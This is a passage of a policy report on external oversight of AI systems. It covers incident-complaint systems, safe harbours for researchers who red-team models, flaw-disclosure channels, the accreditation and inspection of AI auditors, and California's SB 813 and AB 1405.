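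Raji and colleagues propose a national system to which anyone could report harm caused by an algorithm, and suggest that a regulator with few auditors should use these reports to help decide where to send its auditors. Raji presented an earlier version of the proposal at a Stanford conference in 2021. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), she thought the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was well placed to carry it out because it already had an incident database and enforcement powers.

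Several American agencies run systems of this kind. The Food and Drug Administration collects reports of side effects and re-examines products that attract repeated complaints. The Federal Aviation Administration has a reporting system for aviation safety, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes complaints about financial companies. Reports also become more useful as they accumulate. In 2012, for example, researchers published a method for finding hidden drug interactions in the Food and Drug Administration's reports.

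In the AI version, a regulator would look for systems that are the subject of repeated reports and would pay outside auditors to examine them, through a tender or a bounty for each flaw found. Twitter had already offered a bounty for finding bias in one of its own algorithms. Under the proposal, a public body would run the competition, so a company could not choose which of its products to leave out.

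People can complain about an algorithm only if they know it was used. A rejected tenant may never learn that software scored the application. Raji and colleagues note that companies and agencies seldom disclose such uses, so outsiders have to rely on press reports, social media and a few disclosure rules for public bodies.

Chatbot users at least know what they are using, but someone who gets a model's help with a weapon has no reason to report it, so complaints would rarely cover the most serious kinds of misuse. There are also so few frontier developers that a regulator could audit them all without waiting for complaints. Reports would be more useful for deciding what auditors should look for at these companies.

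### Do complaints point to real problems?

The better of Raji and colleagues' two main examples comes from nursing homes, where one study found that complaints predicted how homes performed at later inspections. Residents and their families see the care every day, so they know more about it than an occasional visitor. Tax collection also shows the value of well-informed reporters, since people are far more likely to pay what they owe when banks and employers report their income than when they report it themselves.

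The vaccine example is much weaker. Raji and colleagues write that the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, an American database of suspected side effects, predicts true safety concerns with new vaccines. They cite one 2004 review by David and Mark Geier, who also used the database to argue that a mercury-based preservative in vaccines was linked to autism. Larger studies did not support that claim. Anyone can file a report in the database, and a report does not establish that the vaccine caused the illness, though it can raise a suspicion that researchers then test by other means. Reports in an AI incident database would also need testing, which is the purpose of the audit.

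Complaint records also reflect who files complaints. Residents of low-income and minority areas are less likely to report bad streets or nuisances to 311, the telephone line that many American cities run for such problems. The evidence on financial complaints is mixed. Raji and colleagues say that early complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau came, if anything, more from minority neighbourhoods, while more recent ones show a bias like that of 311. But the paper they cite for the early complaints dates from 2013 and the one for the recent complaints from 2012, so the two are poor evidence of a change over time.

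Complaint counts could mislead a regulator if some groups report harm less often than others. In an invented example, one tenant-screening tool wrongly rejects 200 people in a poor district, and another wrongly rejects 100 in a rich one. If 5% of the first group complain and 20% of the second, the regulator receives 10 complaints about the first tool and 20 about the second. If it audits the tool with more complaints, it will choose the one that harmed fewer people.

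Raji and colleagues want the system to adjust for such differences and to seek out reports from minorities. The adjustment is difficult because the regulator has to know how much harm goes unreported. It could find out by auditing some systems at random, but that would use some of the auditors' time that complaints were supposed to save.

### Legal threats against researchers

In 2020 Facebook sent researchers at New York University a cease-and-desist letter about their study of political adverts. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the adverts Facebook showed them. Raji and colleagues call the letter an "order", but it came from the company, not a court. The researchers continued, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, citing privacy, including its obligations under a settlement with the FTC. An FTC official replied publicly that the settlement allowed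 exceptions for good-faith research.

AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, used a similar tool to study how Instagram ranks posts. It ended the project in 2021 after Facebook, Instagram's owner, made objections that AlgorithmWatch took as a legal threat. Facebook denied that it had threatened to sue.

Clearview AI, the facial recognition company, served subpoenas on civil society groups that had scrutinised it. A subpoena demands documents or testimony and does not accuse the recipient of anything, but a small organisation may need a lawyer to respond and may have to hand over correspondence that its sources expected to stay private.

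Many such disputes arise from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, which punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. If a website's terms of service define what is authorised, breaking them could be a crime. Researchers who study discrimination often have to break such terms, for instance by creating fictitious job seekers or collecting data automatically. The academic Christian Sandvig and the journalist Julia Angwin joined the American Civil Liberties Union in campaigning against this use of the law.

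The courts have since reduced the danger. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington concluded that merely breaking a website's terms is not a crime under the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not violated the Act when he searched a database for an improper purpose, because he was entitled to use it. But the Court left open whether a contract or policy, rather than a technical barrier, can make access unauthorised. A company can also still sue for breach of contract or close a researcher's account.

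### Why language models make this harder

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that AI developers have more control over researchers than social media companies did. Researchers usually need an account to use a leading model, and other people cannot see the answers they get. The terms of service also tend to forbid the tests that matter most for safety, such as attempts to get past a model's safeguards.

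Copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted material, and a developer might claim that a jailbreak does so. In 2024 OpenAI responded to the New York Times' copyright lawsuit partly by accusing the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT to produce its evidence.

Longpre and colleagues know of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended during public-interest work. They withhold most details to protect the people involved, but they describe one case. The artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without giving a reason. Southen co-wrote the paper, so this is partly a complaint about his own treatment, though he and Gary Marcus had also published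 the findings in a magazine.

It is unclear how much research such threats prevent. Longpre et al. draw on informal conversations with colleagues and acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who gave up. At an October 2024 workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, said that real examples of stifled research would help him argue for legal protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). The best-known figure concerns social media research, where more than 100 researchers said in 2023 that they had stopped studying X because they feared a lawsuit from Elon Musk.

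### What the safe harbours would cover

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers who follow set rules. Anderljung and colleagues recommend safe harbours against "undue liability or retaliation" but do not design one. They include them under their requirement that scrutineers have a searching attitude, because they expect scrutineers who fear punishment for honest mistakes to rely on checklists. Their argument applies equally to hired auditors and uninvited researchers.

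Longpre and colleagues supply the missing design as a set of commitments that a developer could adopt. They distinguish a legal safe harbour, which protects researchers from lawsuits, from a technical safe harbour, which protects them from account bans. The table compares these with the US Department of Justice's 2022 policy on good-faith security research.

| Protection | What it promises | What it leaves uncovered |
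|---|---|---|
| Legal safe harbour | The company will not sue under anti-hacking or copyright law, waives its terms for the research, and will say publicly that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else sues | Criminal charges; other people's lawsuits; account bans |
| Technical safe harbour | The company will make reasonable efforts not to penalise research accounts, will review applications for access independently, and will offer appeals and restore accounts it closed wrongly | Lawsuits; access deeper than the company chooses to give |
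| Justice Department policy | Federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the anti-hacking law | Private lawsuits; account bans; probably tests for bias or other harms outside security |

The gap in criminal law matters most for tests of illegal content. A researcher who prompts an image generator to see whether it will produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime if it does, and no company can waive criminal liability. Longpre and colleagues think legislation may be necessary here.

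The legal safe harbour is also narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract uses the word "indemnifying", which would normally mean covering a researcher's losses, but the model commitments do not include paying legal costs.

Neither safe harbour gives outside researchers access to base models, training data or unreleased systems. That access still depends on an agreement with the developer.

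### Would this protect bad actors?

A criminal who wants instructions for an attack could claim to be a researcher when a company catches him. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection they propose would depend on what people do, regardless of who they are. To qualify, a researcher must test only systems the company has put in scope, avoid harming users or disrupting services, and stop and report if private data appears. The researcher must also report vulnerabilities promptly and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who breaks these rules loses the protection and can be sued as before.

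In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" in their policies to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider this the most important thing to change, because it lets a company withdraw its promise of legal protection from anyone whose findings embarrass it.

Their answer works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine events after they happen, but less well for account bans. A developer that sees a user extracting steps for making a toxin has to act at once, and an honest researcher's prompts may look the same as a criminal's. If the company reverses a ban on appeal two months later, the researcher loses some time, but a dangerous response that reaches the wrong person can't be taken back.

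Longpre and colleagues offer two ways round this. Universities or non-profit organisations could vet researchers beforehand and give them access through the organisation's own account, so that the developer could trace any misuse to that organisation. Alternatively, the developer could keep control of access but publish its criteria, give reasons for its decisions and allow appeals, ideally with independent review. Vetting in advance guards better against bad actors, but it shuts out people without institutional backing, which might have included Southen. A developer could also still favour friendly institutions as partners.

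### Where to send a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs to know whom to tell. Software security uses coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains why this routine fits AI poorly. Users expect a spam filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is nearly worthless, while a repeatable method of getting past the filter is valuable. Many reports fall somewhere in between, so a vendor can dismiss a valid one as part of the normal error rate, or a critic can present an ordinary mistake as a scandal.

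They propose that developers publish each model's intended uses and limits, and that a flaw be defined as unexpected behaviour outside those bounds. An independent panel would settle disputes. Because a developer could draw the bounds to suit itself, they also want the scope to expand when people commonly use a model in ways its developer had not foreseen.

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and others proposed a scheme for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on that scheme and covers hazards as well as incidents that have already caused harm. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends shared report templates, safe harbours and centres that would pass reports on by subject. Meta might subscribe to reports about its Llama models, for example, and a government agency to those about cybersecurity. Sharing reports matters because the same trick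 often works on several companies' models.

The 2026 paper also examined 12 existing reporting channels, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Eight of the channels had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Many AI researchers they spoke to did not know the channels existed.

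FLARE-AI is a single form that a researcher fills in once and can send to many developers, security agencies and databases. It has six required fields and redirects reports of child sexual abuse material to the proper authorities, since even sending the evidence may be illegal. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts while designing the form, but they have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. It gives the sender no legal protection.

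### What companies and legislators had adopted by late 2026

After reading a draft of the 2024 safe-harbour paper, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though the authors still found the scope ambiguous.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other firms, offered its customers a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if a third party sues. It covers only systems the company owns or controls. The terms are close to the legal safe harbour of 2024, but Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) does not mention an appeals process for account bans or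 name any developer that has adopted them. Anthropic takes vulnerability reports through HackerOne, but that does not mean it has accepted the new terms.

Legislators have concentrated on making companies report incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In November 2026, the state was still making choices about how to implement the law, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

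SB 53 also requires the office to let members of the public report critical incidents, which brings it closer to the complaint system that Raji and colleagues wanted. But the reporting system covers only grave events, such as loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, so a complaint about a biased hiring tool would not qualify. The law's whistleblower protections cover certain employees of the developers, not outside researchers. The law also does not require the office to send an auditor when reports accumulate.

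## Accrediting auditors and overseeing them

A regulator that sends auditors wherever complaints accumulate needs to know which auditors are competent. According to Stanford HAI, Raji acknowledged in 2021 that algorithmic auditing had no professional code of conduct and no standard for a thorough audit. Anyone could sell an algorithmic audit, and buyers had little besides the seller's reputation to judge it by.

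Older professions train their auditors, certify the competent ones, sometimes bar everyone else from practising, and check finished audits. The evidence for training auditors and checking their work is stronger than the evidence for credentials, but the first American laws on AI auditors deal mostly with credentials.

### Training

Raji and colleagues collect several studies in which better-trained auditors did better work. In inspections of suppliers in global supply chains, teams with more training found significantly more violations. Financial audits also tend to be better when the team is experienced and knows the client. These are correlations, and buyers may send their best-trained teams to the suppliers they worry about most.

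The food safety evidence is stronger. One study found that inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, so a restaurant's result depended heavily on which inspector visited. In a randomised trial, training and peer review, in which inspectors look at one another's work, made inspections more accurate and consistent.

Restaurant inspectors disagreed even though they shared a health code. AI auditors have no equivalent, so they may well disagree more, and it is less clear what their training should cover. Brundage and colleagues want independent watchdogs to measure whether AI auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence (inter-rater reliability).

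A simple percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose two auditors each approve 90% of the safety claims they review. Even if they decided at random, they would agree 82% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two auditors agreed on 85% of claims, kappa would be 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, which is poor. High agreement doesn't mean the auditors are right. The auditors in Gujarat would have agreed closely, because they kept reporting pollution just below the legal limit.

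### Accreditation and licensing

Accreditation typically comes from a non-governmental body, whereas a licence is permission to practise from a public authority, but the two overlap in practice. California's Air Resources Board, a state agency, accredits the firms that verify greenhouse gas reports, and a test from an unaccredited laboratory does not satisfy toy makers' legal duty. The supply of auditors depends more on whether people can work without the credential than on whether a government issues it.

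Most research on licensing measures its costs and how far it keeps newcomers out. Raji and colleagues found fewer studies of whether it improves quality, and the results are mixed:

- Accountants: several studies found that raising or lowering the requirements had no meaningful effect on accountants' quality. One of them examined the rule that candidates complete 150 hours of university credit.
- Dentists: stricter licensing did not improve patients' average dental outcomes.
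- Teachers: one study associated stricter licensing with a wider spread in pupils' test scores, while another found no effect on scores.

These studies mostly compare stricter with looser licensing in professions where nearly everybody already needs a licence. They don't measure what would happen if anyone could practise dentistry, which is closer to the situation in AI auditing. They are good evidence against adding more requirements and weaker evidence against having a minimum.

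Raji and colleagues overstate the evidence for accreditation when they conclude that the literature "strongly supports" training, standardisation and accreditation. They show that accreditation is common where the auditee picks the auditor, but they cite no study that compares accredited auditors with unaccredited ones. Gujarat's regulator recertified its audit teams every two years, and the teams still invented readings.

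Accreditation gives an overseer something it can take away. The Food and Drug Administration may withdraw a food auditor's accreditation if the auditor certifies a supplier that investigators later link to an outbreak of illness, or if it refuses to show the agency its records. An overseer of AI auditors could easily copy the rule on records, but the outbreak rule would be harder because a careful auditor may pass a model that later causes harm no reasonable test would have caught.

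Raji and colleagues give three reasons for preferring accreditation through a professional organisation to government licensing:

- Demand for AI audits will probably grow quickly, and licensing reduces the supply of services.
- Government agencies lack the staff, expertise and agility to inspect AI products themselves.
- Accreditation leaves room for some public oversight.

The point about supply is sound, but it applies equally to mandatory accreditation. The point about government capacity is an argument against public inspectors, since states license doctors without employing most of them. The last reason is the most persuasive, because a professional body can write the examination while a public body oversees it. American accounting has worked roughly this way since 2002.

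Raji and colleagues also want accreditation to be open to public interest groups, law firms and journalists. The European Union's Digital Services Act gave special access only to academic researchers, and they object that academics favour questions novel enough to publish. An auditor could lose the credential for selling a company's secrets to a competitor, using its data for purposes other than the audit or failing to keep the data secure.

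### Inspecting the auditors

In addition to relying on credentials, the PCAOB inspects accounting firms under section 104 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It conducts yearly inspections of firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors review how the firm carried out a selection of its audits and assess its system of quality control. If the firm fixes a weakness in its quality control within 12 months, the board keeps its criticism of that weakness out of the public report. Raji and colleagues think this gives firms a reason to fix problems quickly.

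DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) improved audit quality by prompting lower-quality auditors to leave the market. Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect produced better audits than those it was not allowed to inspect, typically auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States.

Lamoreaux's comparison suggests that auditors behave differently when they might be inspected, and the surprise backchecks in Gujarat support this. The comparison isn't an experiment, and places that shut out American inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits, but it is better evidence than exists for accreditation. The finding on exits is less encouraging for AI. Accounting could lose weak firms because many others remained, but a board that drove out half of the organisations able to assess a frontier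 model might leave nobody to do the work.

Inspection by sampling also suits an industry with many audits. If inspectors examine a share *q* of all audits at random, and a firm has produced *k* bad ones, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − q)^k,

assuming that inspectors recognise a bad audit when they see it. With a 20% sample, an accounting firm that has produced ten bad audits has an 89% chance of being caught. An AI auditor that has produced two has only a 36% chance. An AI board would therefore have to inspect most audits, which may be feasible because there are so few of them.

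Brundage and colleagues suggest a stricter check, in which a separate auditor with equivalent access repeats the audit. This is closer to the backchecks than to PCAOB inspections. The developer would have to open its systems twice. It would also have to keep the version of the model that the original auditor examined, because otherwise the two auditors might disagree only because the model had changed.

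### A board for AI auditors

Besides the incident-reporting system, Raji's 2021 proposal at Stanford included an independent audit oversight board that would set standards, certify auditors and oversee the audit process. Certified auditors would get access to company data. Raji hoped the FTC would run the scheme. The agency already had a process for vetting third-party auditors and powers to obtain information that it could share with them.

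In this design, certified outside auditors would get data through a regulator, where they now have to scrape websites or negotiate with lawyers. That access gives them a reason to seek certification without a ban on uncertified auditors, so a critic could still publish a study like *Gender Shades* without approval. It also makes certifying the wrong people more harmful, because they would get the data too.

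Raji and her co-authors kept the proposal for a board in *Outsider Oversight* the following year, but deliberately avoided choosing between legislation, regulation and self-regulation. That is a big omission, because without a law the board could not compel a developer to cooperate or stop a disgraced auditor from working.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues were more cautious about accreditation in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). After surveying and interviewing people in the field, they made six recommendations, and the last was to formalise the evaluation of auditors and "potentially" their accreditation. The others would change the conditions under which auditors work:

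- require independent audits against clearly defined standards;
- notify people when an algorithm makes decisions about them;
- make companies disclose key findings for peer review;
- take account of real-world harm, including through standard ways to report incidents;
- involve the people most likely to suffer the harm.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* reports wide support among auditors for some proposals and disagreement about others. Auditors are well placed to describe the obstacles they face. They are less reliable judges of whether the public needs an accreditation scheme, since they benefit if it raises their standing and keeps competitors out. The two papers are also not quite independent sources, since Raji is an author of both and Buolamwini led *Gender Shades*.

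### Expertise that few people have

Anderljung and colleagues make expertise one of their six ASPIRE requirements. They argue that no individual or team knows enough to judge everything a language model can do, so they want scrutineers from many disciplines, institutions and cultures. By that reasoning, a single credential looks inadequate.

The hardest example Anderljung and colleagues give is biological weapons. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model would help someone build one needs to understand how people try to acquire such weapons and how much harm different pathogens can do. They think perhaps only a few government actors have this knowledge, which makes such experts difficult to hire. They recommend that governments lend their expertise to scrutineers, particularly on national security, and fund research programmes that train evaluators outside the AI companies.

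Government help also makes oversight harder, because experts who work with classified information may be unable to publish the reasons for their verdict, and a professional body may have nobody qualified to judge whether it was sound. An accreditation scheme could certify that such a team is independent and careful with secrets, but the public would mostly have to trust the government that the verdict is right.

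Anderljung and colleagues also mention accreditation, but mainly as a way of deciding who gets access to a model. Someone could be trustworthy with secrets and still be a mediocre auditor, so a scheme that vets people for access should not be presented as a mark of quality.

### The plans of 2026

Brundage and colleagues turn these ideas into a more detailed plan. Their Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program would have a foundation tier that covers AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in specialties such as alignment, cybersecurity or biosecurity. This fits the ASPIRE argument better than one general certificate, because clients could see which specialties a team has and which it lacks. Organisations could earn accreditation through their credentialed staff and quality management systems. People without accreditation could still do limited work, such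 as technical analysis.

A lead auditor would bring the specialists together and take responsibility for the whole audit. For example, a large accounting firm might lead the audit and subcontract the model testing to a specialised non-profit. Brundage and colleagues warn that it can become unclear which organisation is responsible. They cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings.

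They want an "auditor of auditors" above the programme, a non-profit organisation modelled on the PCAOB. It would set baseline standards, grant and revoke accreditation, fine auditors and refer serious violations for enforcement. A government would have final approval of its standards. They prefer this hybrid to an ordinary agency because it could pay staff more than a government would, and they cite as examples FINRA, which oversees American securities firms, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the electrical grid.

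Because the necessary laws may take years, they recommend a stopgap in which AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for regular public reports on the quality of audits. If AI companies paid for the reports, the watchdog would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors, because it would depend on the companies whose auditors it grades. Philanthropists would be a better source of funding.

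By then auditors had begun writing their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum produced AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. Under AEF-1, payment must not depend on the results, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and they should be free to choose their own methods. Brundage and colleagues would check whether a published assessment meets AEF-1 by looking at what it discloses about the evaluator's identity, the scope, limits on access and constraints on publication. The forum also recommends baseline terms for contracts between evaluators and developers.

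AEF-1, as they describe it, covers the conditions of an evaluation more than the competence of the evaluator, so an unskilled team could satisfy all of these points. The standard is still useful because readers can check a disclosure more easily than an evaluator's skill, and evaluators can cite a common standard when a developer proposes a restrictive contract.

### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate auditors as independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a public registry of auditors. The table compares both laws with the accreditation programme that Brundage and colleagues proposed. The details of SB 813 come from the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and those of AB 1405 come from the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

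| Scheme | Who runs it | What an auditor needs | Can auditors work without it? | Grounds for losing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designation (SB 813) | Government Operations Agency | Demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks, skilled staff, independence from the assessed company | Yes | Procedures must consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and security lapses, among other things |
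| Registration (AB 1405) | Government Operations Agency | A fee, specified information and adherence to rules on independence and conduct | No, for "covered" audits from 1 January 2029 | Violations of the law |
| Accreditation programme (proposed) | The AI evaluation field, with an oversight body | Baseline competence, with optional specialties | Yes, in limited roles; some buyers might insist on it | Serious breaches of auditing standards |

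California has split the two functions of a licence, testing competence and keeping unlicensed people out of the market, between two laws. AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from part of the market, but its digest mentions no test of competence. SB 813 covers competence, but it does not require developers to hire a designated organisation or undergo an audit. A developer can therefore comply with both laws without commissioning an audit, unless another law requires one.

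The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation under SB 813. It must consider whether an applicant employs people with sufficient technical expertise and can identify suitable metrics, but the law does not define how much expertise is sufficient. Designated organisations will report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but the law does not require them to report their findings.

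SB 813 gives evaluators an official status but does not require any evaluations. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, nevertheless credits the law with establishing independent evaluations of AI. The release also describes it as the first law of its kind in the nation and calls its framework voluntary.

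AB 1405 comes closer to supervising auditors. Members of the public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors must sign and date a statement that they followed the law. They may not negotiate for a job with the auditee during the audit, or retaliate against staff who report wrongdoing.

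The registry's reach depends on what counts as a covered audit. SB 813 defines one as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a voluntary test of whether a model can hack a bank may fall outside the registry, as would an academic's uninvited study of a product's outputs. Researchers like Buolamwini and Gebru would then not have to register, but the registry would also leave out much of the work that frontier evaluators do.

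Judging by the text of SB 813 and the digest of AB 1405, neither law requires the agency to inspect a sample of finished audits. The state will act on complaints and on auditors' reports about themselves. An auditee that has bought a lenient audit is unlikely to complain, and the registry lacks inspections, the part of the PCAOB's system with the best evidence behind it.

### Whether credentials start a race to the bottom

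An official credential can make bad audits easier to sell. Cautious customers who would otherwise ask who did an audit and how may check only for the credential, and accredited auditors then compete on price, speed and leniency. Some car owners similarly shop around for an easy emissions test. The problem is worse if several bodies issue credentials, because auditors can then choose a lenient accreditor.

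An early version of SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models as safe. In later injury lawsuits, the developer of a certified model would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff could show otherwise. Developers would therefore have benefited from certification even if nobody believed it, and a certifier could have attracted customers by being lenient. The attorney general would have set minimum requirements and rules on conflicts of interest, which might have limited this problem.

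Legislators dropped the presumption. Under the enacted law, a court may treat an audit that followed an identified standard as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive. A plaintiff's lawyer can attack a shoddy audit, which gives developers some reason to buy a good one. The legislature also dropped a later plan for a state commission. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have written minimum standards based on California law and advanced safety standards based on emerging best practice. The advanced standards might have given strict auditors a way to distinguish themselves.

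AI developers can already shop for lenient auditors without an accreditation system, so the objection does not rule one out. It does mean that accredited auditors' work should be inspected regularly, and that lawmakers should be careful about which benefits they attach to accreditation.

### Who might capture the overseer

*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* argues that organisations inevitably translate the law into projects of their own, so the people who run an auditing system shape what it becomes. Developers and auditors are the two groups most likely to capture an AI audit board.

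SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups on standards and criteria that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Engineers know things that officials don't, and the requirement that they come from competing companies may be meant to stop one company from writing rules that suit only itself. But competing developers share an interest in undemanding audits. The bill lists consumer, labour and civil society groups only among the parties that the agency consults "as appropriate".

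AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants and their firms who meet certain conditions from some of its reporting duties and its standards of independence, and sends complaints about them to the California Board of Accountancy for investigation. This avoids supervising the same people twice. The board has experience with conflicts of interest, but it has little obvious basis for judging whether an accountant tested a language model properly.

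Auditors could also capture an accreditation scheme that they run themselves. Brundage and colleagues ask "the AI evaluation ecosystem" to establish the programme, so the organisations seeking accreditation would help to design the test. American accountants largely supervised themselves in this way until Enron. The proposed public oversight body is meant to correct for this self-supervision, but if the auditors' programme starts years earlier, its rules and first members may be hard to replace.

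To protect the oversight body, Brundage and colleagues recommend several sources of funding, published rules on conflicts of interest, and substantial board membership from outside both the AI and auditing industries. They also worry about governments, and suggest that several share the power to appoint and remove board members. Sharing this power would make it harder for one government to shield its national champion, but the arrangement would be slow to negotiate. If appointments required unanimity, any one government could also hold them up.

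### Too few experts

Every part of these schemes needs people who understand frontier models, and there may be only a few hundred people doing dedicated safety evaluation. Oversight boards would recruit inspectors from the same group that performs the audits, so inspectors would often know the people they inspect, and each inspector hired would leave one fewer auditor.

Fees could add to the shortage. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the auditor programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $50,000 a year. A flat fee that large could shut out a small non-profit organisation, though it would hardly matter to a big accounting firm. However, the state's general fund could cover part of the cost, and the enacted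 version may cost a different amount.

Legal risk may also deter auditors. A developer whose share price falls after a critical report might sue, and auditors usually have far less money than developers. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will therefore refuse to audit the riskiest systems. They favour a limited legal safe harbour for auditors who follow established practice, but warn against one so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

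Brundage and colleagues' main answer to the shortage of auditors is to recruit from universities. Graduate students and professors already have many of the technical skills, could use the extra income, and would mostly need training in audit methods. But many of them may want to work for an AI company later, which gives them a reason to avoid criticizing one now. Cooling-off periods address that problem but shrink the pool of auditors further. Where a long period would be too restrictive, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a recent employee of a frontier company could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task, without leading the audit. They acknowledge that the lead auditor might then lead in name only while the subcontractor does the real work.

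California's legislators faced the same choice. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted law prohibits job negotiations only during the audit, so an auditor can apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends. Otherwise, the law relies on a general ban on relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence.

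## Fixed standards and open-ended search

Even a skilled auditor whom nobody can dismiss needs something to check a model against. Financial auditing is hard to copy mainly because there are no agreed rules for dangerous capabilities, and the two central proposals respond to this problem differently. Raji and colleagues want auditors to ask precise questions, while Anderljung and colleagues want people who will look for dangers that no standard covers.

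### Two conclusions compared

Suppose an auditor is checking whether a software company recorded its revenue according to the rules. A customer paid the company $3.6 million on 1 July for a three-year subscription. Accounting rules generally let a company count such money as revenue only as it provides the service, so this year's accounts should show six months' worth, or $600,000. If the company counted the whole payment as revenue, it overstated its revenue by $3 million. The auditor compares this error with a threshold, say $2 million, above which a mistake could influence investors. Accountants call an error above that threshold material, and the auditor would want the company to correct it.

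Financial auditors have an agreed rule for what counts as revenue and can sample from a complete list of contracts. Some accounting questions are less clear-cut, such as whether a bank's borrowers will repay their loans, but auditors still share a method for judging them.

An auditor's conclusion that a model gives no serious help with weapons is meaningful only in comparison with another source, such as a search engine. If 10% of novices in a trial completed a difficult laboratory step using the internet, and 15% did so when they could also use the model, no rule would determine whether that difference was serious. The difference would add 50 successes if 1,000 people tried but only 0.1 if two did, and an auditor has no good way of knowing how many will try.

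The evidence is also weaker because nobody can list all the ways of asking a model for help. The auditor therefore can't draw a fair sample, and failed attempts give only a lower bound on the model's abilities.

American accounting has two sets of rules, as Raji and colleagues explain in a footnote. Generally Accepted Accounting Principles guide companies in preparing their statements, and Generally Accepted Auditing Standards guide the auditors who check them. AI evaluators have begun to write something like the auditing standards, such as AEF-1, which covers the conditions under which they work, but for dangerous capabilities they have no real equivalent of the accounting principles.

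Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI audits had no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria. Auditors also lacked agreement on materiality, such as how much a model's capabilities must change before they should look again. They can take criteria from laws, international standards and the developer's own safety policy, but if they rely mostly on the policy, they are in effect judging the developer by its own rules. Certification is harder still because, according to Mökander and colleagues, it requires predefined standards. For now, an auditor can report its findings on a frontier model but has little basis for certifying the model as safe.

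### The case for precise questions

Vague questions made audits of companies' environmental and social records hard to interpret, and Raji and colleagues expect the same problem in AI. They cite a 2012 study of climate reporting that recommended separate standards for each industry, specifying the figures companies should report. Proposed AI laws were also vague. The European Union's Digital Services Act covers the recommender systems of very large online platforms, and the US Algorithmic Accountability Act covers the deliberately broad category of "automated decision systems". Neither gave auditors much idea of what performance to expect, and no auditor could examine an entire platform alone.

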